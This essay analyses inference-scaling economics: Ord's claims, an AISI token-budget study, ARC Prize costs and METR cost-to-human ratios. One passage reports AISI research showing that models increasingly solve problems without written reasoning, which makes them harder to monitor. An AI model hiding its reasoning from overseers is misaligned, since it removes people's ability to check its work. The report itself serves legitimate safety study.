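### Trading training for inference

Developers can sometimes reach the same performance by using less compute for training and more for inference, or the reverse. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites estimates that ten times more inference often helps as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. Matching the hundredfold increase in pre-training from one GPT generation to the next would then take 100 to 10,000 times as much inference.

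In his essay on RL, Ord uses a middle figure of 1,000 times as much inference for an improvement worth one GPT generation. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, he concludes that the same improvement would take a million times as much RL. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each chip in a 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of the same size.

The estimate is very uncertain because it squares the inference figure, so a range of 100 to 10,000 becomes 10,000 to 100 million. If better methods had doubled the RL slope, the middle estimate would be 1,000 instead of a million, which is still expensive but much less implausible. The claim that RL is nearly exhausted therefore depends heavily on whether Denain's objection is right.

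*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses published test results to estimate how much extra inference compute can make up for less training compute. Among models trained with about 10²⁵ calculations, the best reached 70% on GPQA Diamond with 111,300 tokens. The models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but the token counts differ by about 14-fold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The models also differ in more than training compute.

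Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer could replace a model that costs $1 billion to train with one that costs $100 million but needs 14 times as many tokens, at the same cost per token. The developer would save $900 million on training but pay an extra 13 times the larger model's inference bill. The smaller model would be cheaper overall only if running the larger one would have cost less than about $69 million over its lifetime. If the smaller model's tokens cost a third as much, that limit rises to about $245 million.

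Ord says that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. At that level of use, cutting the training budget this way would cost far more than it saved. It makes more sense for a few difficult problems, because a developer can use 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on those and the normal amount on everything else. For popular models, developers tend to do the opposite. Ruiloba Portilla finds that they increasingly train smaller models on more text than the standard formula for efficient training recommends, which makes the models cheaper to run.

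The trade-off between training and inference also has limits. On a graph, the combinations that reach a given score form a rough L. Near the bend, a developer can use less of one and more of the other. Along one arm, the model is so weakly trained that extra tokens no longer help, so no amount of inference can make up for further cuts to training. Along the other, the model already uses so little inference that more training can hardly reduce it.

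The position of the bend depends on the task. Ord expects inference to help most where a model can check its answers, as in maths and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because it could already handle most of the work.

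Developers can also train a model to reproduce the results it gets with extra inference. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program ran it thousands of times per turn to look ahead and find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and repeated the process with the improved network. If language models can similarly learn to get the results of long reasoning with less reasoning, developers would pay for the gain once, in training, instead of on every use. This may be the most promising way around Ord's argument, but outsiders can't see how far developers have taken it.

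### What Ord predicts

Ord's more dramatic sentences suggest that progress is about to stop. In October 2025, he wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that AI developers "may have lost the ability" to turn more compute into more intelligence. In the paper version a month later, he changed this to "may be losing the ability" and allowed for "another jump or two" from RL, where the original allowed for only one.

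In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, Ord clarified that he doesn't expect companies to stop scaling pre-training, RL or inference. He expects compute growth to contribute about half as much to progress as before, which is his rough summary of several trends. Better research ideas could still speed up progress, and someone may discover a new way to use compute. He expected only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, partly because RL still had room to grow and developers were about to receive many new chips. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards.

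This prediction is hard to test because continued fast progress could mean either that a new method has replaced the weakening ones or that Ord underestimated the existing methods. He also warns that testers who ignore cost can miss the problem, since higher scores may come from spending more on each task. RL works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, so test scores may rise faster than models' abilities on other tasks.

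### How running costs could slow progress

High running costs could slow progress most directly through customers, who may not pay enough for expensive answers to fund the next model. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord put numbers on his example of an AI that costs more than the workers it could replace. Suppose it would cost $1 an hour to run if developers had reached its level of capability through pre-training. If they needed 10,000 times more inference instead, it would cost $10,000 an hour. He added that it wouldn't stay that expensive forever.

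Higher running costs slow progress only if the cost of the best answers rises faster than their value to customers and the developer depends on revenue from selling them. Ben West argued in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that an AI that can do a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. OpenAI describes a cycle in which more compute produces better models, which bring in revenue that pays for more compute. Ord suspects that the causation runs mostly the other way, with revenue determining how much compute OpenAI can afford. A developer can rely on investors or sell cheaper models while its best one is too expensive for most people. If the cost of a fixed level of ability falls as fast as Epoch AI thinks, the developer may not have to wait long before more customers can afford that level.

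Popular models could slow progress for the opposite reason, by taking chips away from research. A company might use 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research and training. If the average answer then needs 50% more chip time and demand stays the same, serving customers takes 90% of the chips and leaves 10% for research and training. This happens only if the company can't get more chips quickly and chooses to protect its service. It could instead raise prices, limit use or let customers wait. Over time, a profitable service can pay for more research chips than it took.

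Long outputs can also slow down training. In RL, a model has to finish an attempt before the developer can score it and train on the result. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 32,000 tokens takes more than five minutes, and one of a million tokens takes nearly three hours. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, but each one takes just as long. Khatri and colleagues let training continue while the model was writing new attempts, but paused training whenever it got eight updates ahead.

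Raising the maximum length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens made the model improve more slowly at first, but it eventually overtook the version with shorter outputs. Longer attempts therefore slow progress mainly when a developer doesn't have enough compute to train past that point. The slowdown is worse if attempts keep getting longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. This might also help explain why RL improved so slowly in OpenAI's charts.

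Testing a model gets more expensive too. If a test has 300 tasks and each needs four attempts at $50 each, one full run costs $60,000. A large developer can easily afford that for a finished model, but it may want to compare dozens of versions during training. The cost slows development if cheaper tests can't identify the best version, or if a release has to wait for outside testers with small budgets. Ord expects the compute that testers can usefully spend on safety evaluations to grow faster than their staff. Testers who save money by setting a low token budget may underestimate what a model can do.

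## Controlled tests of how much extra tokens improve results

How much a low token budget reduces a model's measured ability depends on the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Every model took the same five tests with the same software and instructions.

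SWE-Bench Pro has real software engineering tasks, and TerminalBench has command-line tasks. FrontierMath has very hard maths problems. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many subjects, and HealthBench has medical conversations, which a grader scores against physicians' checklists. The team used only 12 tasks from FrontierMath and between 86 and 100 from each of the other tests.

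Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, the model received automated feedback on whether each answer it submitted was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the attempt ended when it got full marks. In the other five, it received only a neutral acknowledgement. Across all the models and 398 tasks, that comes to 23,880 attempts.

The token budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model stopped the attempt if it judged that at least the last three answers all meant the same thing. The team also capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per step, so a larger budget allowed more steps and more answers, but not longer reasoning within a step.

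McFadyen and colleagues added results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The token budgets for the two tests went up to 50 million and 100 million.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

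The team compared each model's score at the full budget with its score at the budget testers usually allow. The gains below are averages over the six models, with the spread the study reports. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that scores rise with the logarithm of the budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
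|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench and HealthBench both gained little, but for different reasons. The team raised the TerminalBench budget by only 37%, and a gain of 1.3 points from such a small increase is steep. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget did almost nothing. (The 9 points for TerminalBench stretch a small increase a long way, so that figure is rough.)

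The usual budgets are rough estimates too. The TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro leaderboards limit time or turns instead of tokens, so the team estimated how many tokens its own models had used by those limits and took the top of the range. For TerminalBench, that corresponds to a limit of 3.3 hours, but the median task allows 15 minutes. A tester who follows the normal limits may therefore miss more than 1.3 points.

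All these slopes are much flatter than the 30 points per tenfold increase that Ord read off OpenAI's o1 chart. This may be partly because the o1 chart started from very little computation, whereas these gains start from budgets that testers already consider adequate. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spreads are nearly as large as the gains, so the averages are a poor guide to any one model's gain.

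Models rarely used their whole token budget, so raising it tenfold doesn't mean paying ten times as much. Without feedback, they exhausted the budget in 6% of FrontierMath attempts and 2% of attempts at Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly all the other attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. On TerminalBench, however, 34% of attempts ran out of tokens.

### When a curve counts as flat

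McFadyen and colleagues also looked at whether scores were still rising at the largest budget. They compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

They counted the curve as having reached a plateau if its slope over the last doubling of the token budget was below one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, that doubling had to add less than about 0.3 points.

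One or two late successes can be enough for a curve to miss that threshold. Each Humanity's Last Exam curve is based on 500 attempts, so two more successes in the second half of the model's budget add 0.4 points, and the curve counts as still rising. Each FrontierMath curve is based on only 60 attempts, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and has the same effect.

By this definition, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones.

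Results can stop improving with more tokens because the model can't do the remaining steps or because it has already done most of the task. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, apparently because the later steps were too hard for it, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. More tokens would have helped neither model much, but a more capable model would have improved on Sonnet 4.5's result far more than on Mythos Preview's.

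### What newer models do better

If new models improved only by spending more, an old model with the same budget would match them. It didn't. On every test except HealthBench, later models tended to score higher at the largest budget. McFadyen and colleagues divided this improvement into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
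- Reliability is how often it succeeds at those tasks.

They estimated how each part changes with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table uses these estimates to show the change from the oldest model to the newest, which were released ten months apart for the main tests and a year apart for the capture-the-flag challenges. "Unclear" means they found no statistically significant change.

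| Test | Reach | Output tokens per solved task | Output tokens, tasks every model could solve | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | +49 points | −75% | −60% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | −39% | +15 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | −22% | +10 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | unclear | too few tasks | +61 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | unclear | unclear | +22 points |
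| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | −37% | unclear |

The fourth column matters most for the cost argument because it compares only the tasks that all the models could solve. Newer models can also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, so an average over everything they solve could make them look wasteful. On four of the six tests, the newest model needed 22% to 60% fewer output tokens for the same tasks.

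This is strong evidence against the claim that new models improve only by using more tokens. It is consistent with Ord's estimate that most of Claude Sonnet 3.7's improvement came from longer reasoning, because Ord compared it with a model that didn't reason before answering, while all six models in the main AISI comparison did reason first. Long reasoning greatly increased the number of tokens per answer, and later models reversed some of that increase.

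The study does support a narrower version of Ord's concern. Extra tokens raised scores most on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the two tests on which newer models didn't become clearly more efficient. Newer models improved on the best scores they could achieve on all six tests, a more consistent gain than the one in efficiency. Once they had begun solving tasks, they also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag challenges. Customers can spend less on the tasks they had last year, but they have more reason than before to pay for a large token budget if they want the best results a new model can produce.

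The FrontierMath figures are the weakest evidence. They come from only twelve tasks, and the team warns that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

### Knowing which answer is right

The study gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct, even if the model was never told that the answer was correct. A customer who receives 12 different answers to a medical question can't pick out the correct one this way. When the study counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

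Feedback on correctness made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing resubmission raised the success rate there by 25 points with feedback and by 9 points without it. Programmers can often get such feedback easily by running tests. People with open-ended questions usually can't, so their gains would probably be closer to those without feedback.

The team also compared a single attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of the budget each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Using ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where the three newest models did worse than with one long attempt. Better models may therefore do better with long attempts, which cost more to serve.

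McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound on what extra computation can do, because they used one simple set-up for everything. Software designed for a particular task might get more out of the same budget. But counting any correct answer as a success tends to overstate the benefit to an ordinary user.

### From tokens to dollars

The cost of ten million tokens depends on their type. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, they would cost $2 if they were all cached input and $400 if they were all output. Most of an agent's tokens are probably cached input. In their survey of earlier tests, McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 and a budget of up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones. If $80 was enough to use the whole budget, the average price was about 80 cents per million tokens.

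*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measures budgets in dollars instead. It compares AI agents on security tasks by replaying finished attempts and counting only successes that stayed within a spending limit, such as 80 cents. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents solved more as the limit rose. On BOTS v1, a test of investigating attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some weaker agents. Because the BOTS v1 result compares different models, it doesn't rule out that Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with a bigger budget.

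The longest public record of scores alongside costs comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that sets puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs of an early version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

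| | Fewer samples | More samples |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The second run cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle. The dollar figures for the model are estimates because OpenAI never sold this version. ARC Prize later revised them using the price of a different model, o3-pro. OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public practice puzzles.

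The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 53% at medium effort, and OpenAI said customers couldn't get as much computation as the early version had used. The December result showed what was possible with almost no limit on spending, four months before customers could buy a weaker version.

Later models did far better without spending more. These are the results on the harder ARC-AGI-2, with the figure for Opus 4.5 from Knoop (2025), in *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, and those for Opus 4.8 from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*:

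| Model | Tested | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | $2.52 | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | $2.20 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 2026 | $1.68 | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 2026 | $2.39 | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 2026 | $2.74 | 72.1% |

The score rose by nearly 70 points in little more than a year, at about the same cost per puzzle. Within Opus 4.8, going from low to medium effort added 9 points for an extra 71 cents, but going from medium to high added less than half a point for another 35 cents. Some of the progress between models may come from developers training on similar puzzles, which would make these puzzles cheaper to solve without making other work cheaper.

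ARC Prize's third test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games that come without instructions. When it launched in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to the trade magazine R&D World. Opus 4.8 then reached about 1.5% in a run that cost roughly $10,000. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 in ARC Prize's standard set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a second set-up, which kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarised long histories. At the same effort setting, the score rose to 98.6% and the cost fell to $17,332.

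Higher effort made these runs cheaper. In the second set-up, Astra cost $23,457 with reasoning switched off and $17,332 at maximum effort. In the standard set-up, it cost $49,791 with reasoning off and $26,098 at maximum effort, where it also scored 27 points higher. A likely explanation is that a model that works out a game's rules early needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request. Thinking more at each step can lower the total cost of a long task, so tokens per step are a bad measure of that total.

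By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Many smaller models had caught up on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test, but not on ARC-AGI-3, the newest. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Customers who needed the ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests still had only a few models to choose from.

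### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The curves in the AISI study can't fall, because a model keeps its credit after finding a correct answer. Other researchers have scored only the final answer and sometimes found that more reasoning makes it worse.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) made a model keep reasoning after it would normally have stopped. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, but was down to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. At that length, a customer would pay for more than 14 times as many reasoning tokens as at 1,100 and get accuracy 17 points lower. Few customers would force a model to continue like this, so the experiment shows that extra reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does in practice.

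The point at which extra reasoning starts to hurt seems to depend on how hard the problem is. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked when models changed their answers to individual problems, and put that point at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. A fixed token budget will therefore be too large for some problems and too small for others.

Whether extra tokens help also depends on the model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on problems that contained irrelevant details. Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, both when the researchers asked for more reasoning and when the models chose the length themselves. OpenAI's o3 stayed almost perfect throughout. On another task, OpenAI's models improved with longer reasoning while Claude models got worse, but Claude Opus 4 still scored higher than OpenAI's models.

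ARC Prize's 2025 analysis of o3 is weaker evidence for the same effect. Answers that took longer were more often wrong, but the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since harder puzzles take longer and are easier to get wrong. A more informative comparison covers puzzles that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, where high effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer.

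This means that some of the tokens customers pay for are wasted, and training like Meta's for Muse Spark could reduce that waste. The savings are likely to be smaller on the hardest tasks, where scores were still rising after millions of tokens.

### Solving problems without writing out the steps

Models can also do more of the work before they write anything. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) is mainly about safety, since people can't check reasoning that a model doesn't write down, but one of its experiments also bears on cost. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The earlier models AISI tested had only solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most.

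That is a large jump compared with the trend in Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measured the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete without written reasoning. This length doubled about once a year, while other researchers had found a doubling time of roughly six months for software tasks with written reasoning. At the slower rate, going from six minutes to 40 would take almost three years. The two groups used different problems, though, and maths may be unusually favourable.

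Redwood Research also found that most of the gains in ability since GPT-4 came from written reasoning, which fits Ord's account of recent progress. If GPT-6 Astra's result carries over to other work, customers may need fewer reasoning tokens, but each token might cost more because a model that does more work per token may be larger and more expensive to run.

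## What AI agents cost compared with human workers

Employers can compare an AI agent with a human worker by using the cost ratio, which is the inference cost of a task divided by what a person would earn for doing it. At a ratio of 3%, an agent does $100 worth of human work for $3. Ord fears that the ratio will rise with each new model, making the best agents harder to afford even as they take on longer work. Ord and a later critic reached opposite conclusions about the trend, although both used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents.

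### Time horizons

METR measures an agent's ability by how long people take to do the same tasks. The current test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

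Each agent then makes about six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *α* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit that agent's results. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is how long people take on tasks that GPT-5 has an even chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long agents take. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do. GPT-5's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solves about a third, always fails another third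 and gets mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) calculated that horizons have doubled every 196 days over the long run. METR last added a model to its public chart in May 2026, and warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The cost comparisons based on these data therefore don't cover the latest models on sale at the end of 2026.

### Ord's hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to find out how much it costs to have an agent do work that takes a human an hour. METR told him that its total spending would be misleading. It lets agents run until their results stop improving, and often far longer, so the total can be many times larger than necessary.

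He used a chart from METR's GPT-5 results instead. It shows the time horizon each model reaches at different spending limits per task, counting an attempt as a failure if the agent hadn't finished when it hit the limit. Ord's measure is

hourly cost = spending limit per task ÷ time horizon at that limit

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Human engineers roughly follow the $120-per-hour line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves start steeper than this line and later flatten.

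The "sweet spot" is the point where a model's curve touches the line with the lowest hourly cost. Up to that point, doubling the limit more than doubles the horizon. Beyond it, returns diminish. Ord defines the "saturation point" as the point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
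|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Horizon of 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Horizon of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Best rate | $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5's spending limit has to rise roughly 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, to extend its horizon less than threefold, from 45 minutes to two hours. To reach its full horizon, o3 needs a limit of $525 per task and still fails half the time, while an engineer would cost $180.

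Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend shows what agents can do when cost is almost no constraint, and what ordinary employers can afford will fall further behind it.

There is little evidence of a rise over time. Ord compared cost with horizon length and did not plot it against release date. The models in his chart don't suggest a steady rise either, since o3 came out about three months before Grok 4 but its sweet spot was 100 times more expensive. METR also appears to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower and warned readers not to rely on the comparison with human pay. If o3 cost a fifth as much, its figure would be $70 instead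 of $350.

He found the same pattern in a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, which avoids the problem with o1's price. The gap between OpenAI's models and the others was smaller on that chart.

Dividing by the horizon adds further noise. METR (2026) corrected its statistical method, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That would raise an hourly cost calculated this way by up to 25%. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. In that range, a slight improvement in a model can lengthen its horizon several times over and reduce its hourly cost proportionally.

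### Larger tasks and higher spending

Writing for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argued that agents may be costing more to run because their tasks are getting larger. Suppose last year's agent did a one-hour task for $4 and this year's does a four-hour task for $16. Both agents cost about 3% as much as a human paid $120 an hour to do the same task, so developers could repeat this improvement many times without making agents less competitive.

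If this year's agent needed $64 for the four-hour task, the ratio of its cost to human pay would be 13%. Part of the improvement would then have come from spending more relative to human pay. That can't continue for long, because a ratio of 3% can double only five times before the agent costs as much as the person.

Greenblatt drew hypothetical curves to show how he expected an agent's cost to change with task length. In these curves, cost rises in proportion to task length up to a point, after which extra spending helps less and less. With a better model, cost remains proportional for longer tasks. He suspected that most progress in 2025 consisted of extending this proportional range, but thought that AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad had probably depended partly on spending much more relative to human cost.

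Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for the length of the task, so this distinction alone doesn't refute him. But Greenblatt also objected that Ord's curves show what happens when METR cuts an agent off early, and an agent told it has only $2 to spend may work differently from one that METR stops at $2 without warning. GPT-5 looks especially bad on this measure because it tends to leave part of the task until its budget has nearly run out. Ord accepted the point.

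### What successful attempts cost

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual attempts. For each model's successes on tasks close to its time horizon, the reply divided the estimated cost of the tokens by the human cost of the same task. The median ratio for current frontier models was about 3%, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's human rate, and it had not risen as models improved.

The author also tested whether progress depends on letting agents spend more. For a given task length, the chance of an affordable success is

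P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(cost within the cap, given success)

The "affordable time horizon" is the length of the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within a cost cap. For example, an agent that solves 80% of one-hour tasks, and stays within the cap on three quarters of those, has a 60% chance of an affordable success, so its horizon is at least one hour. With caps ranging from a quarter of human cost down to 1/32, the affordable time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap. These doubling times are all shorter than METR's 196 days, which covers a much longer period. The tightest caps ruled out some models completely.

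The two methods disagree because a model's horizon depends on its results at every task length. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29, but under Ord's method its horizon reaches that range only when the limit is more than $10 per task. Raising the limit above $10 lengthened GPT-5's horizon mainly because it could then finish some tasks of four to 16 hours.

A made-up case shows how this affects Ord's figures. Suppose an agent always spends $2 for each hour a task would take a human. It solves most one-hour tasks and a few eight-hour tasks, so its horizon is two hours. To keep the eight-hour successes, METR must allow $16 per task. Ord's formula divides $16 by two hours and gives $8 an hour, four times the agent's actual rate. By the reply's estimate, his method overstates the median cost in METR's data by nine to 64 times, depending on the model.

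Ord's limit is useful for setting an agent's budget before knowing how long its task is. But customers pay for the tokens an agent uses, so the cost of individual attempts is the better guide to what the work costs.

The 3% figure counts only successes, and agents may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap. Including failures raised the typical ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which had run up large costs on tasks they didn't solve, but changed it little for most other models. If GPT-5 failed half its attempts at tasks of about an hour and a half, and every failure cost $10, each success would cost $11.29 including one failure, or 6% of the $180 an engineer would earn.

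METR's records give only the total number of tokens per attempt. The author assumed that half were input and half were output, and multiplied the total by the average of the two prices. An output token costs five to eight times as much as an input token, so this method would understate the cost by a factor of at most 1.8, even if every token were output. It could overstate the cost by much more. In the earlier example of a 50-step agent on Claude Fable 5.2, the job would cost about $1.75 with caching if the agent wrote half of the new text itself. The even split gives $31 if the total counts every rereading of the history. The author checked the approximation against a few attempts for which METR had recorded the exact cost and found it reasonable.

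The human cost used in the ratio may be too high. METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and says that an expert would probably be faster. If an experienced employee needs only a third of the time, the ratio triples. For GPT-5, combining this with the $10 failures and the worst case for token prices raises the ratio to about a third, which is far above 3% but still makes the agent cheaper than the employee.

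These errors affect Ord's claim, which is about the trend, only if they differ between old and new models. One of them does, because the author priced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, at twice what Anthropic charged, which could hide a rise in the ratios. Differences in the software around each model could also distort the trend in either direction. The case that ratios haven't risen is stronger than Ord's case that they have, because it is based on more models and on the measured cost of each attempt, but it depends on rough prices.

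### The cost of trying again

Retries make long tasks more expensive than these ratios suggest. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Under this rule, the agent's time horizon is a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

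If a task is *n* half-lives long, the chance of success is

*p* = 2^(−*n*)

Let *E* be the expected number of attempts until one succeeds. The agent always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it has to start again:

*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *E*, so *E* = 1 ÷ *p* = 2^*n*

If one attempt costs a fraction *r* of human pay, a success on a task *n* half-lives long costs *r* × 2^*n* times that pay. The agent and the person cost the same when *n* = log₂(1 ÷ *r*). With *r* at 3%, the break-even length is about five half-lives, or 11.5 hours for an agent with GPT-5's horizon. Cutting the price of tokens tenfold adds 3.3 half-lives to the break-even length, while doubling the half-life doubles the break-even length in hours. As tasks get longer, greater reliability therefore soon becomes worth more than cheaper tokens.

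Gus Hamilton later reanalysed METR's data and found that a Weibull curve may fit about as well. On this curve, an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute as it gets further into a task. The expected number of attempts is 2^(*n*^*κ*), where *κ* measures how steady the risk is. Ord's rule is the case where *κ* is 1. Hamilton estimated values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and Ord thinks he is probably right. The table uses 0.7 and assumes that every attempt costs 3% of human pay:

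| Task length (in time horizons) | Attempts, Ord's rule | Cost ratio | Attempts, Weibull | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6% | 2 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 | 12% | 3.1 | 9% |
| 4 | 16 | 48% | 6.2 | 19% |
| 5 | 32 | 96% | 8.5 | 25% |
| 8 | 256 | 770% | 19.5 | 59% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,070% | 32 | 97% |

The break-even length is about twice as long on the Weibull curve. Most of METR's useful data is on tasks near the horizon, where the two curves barely differ, so the bottom rows are extrapolations.

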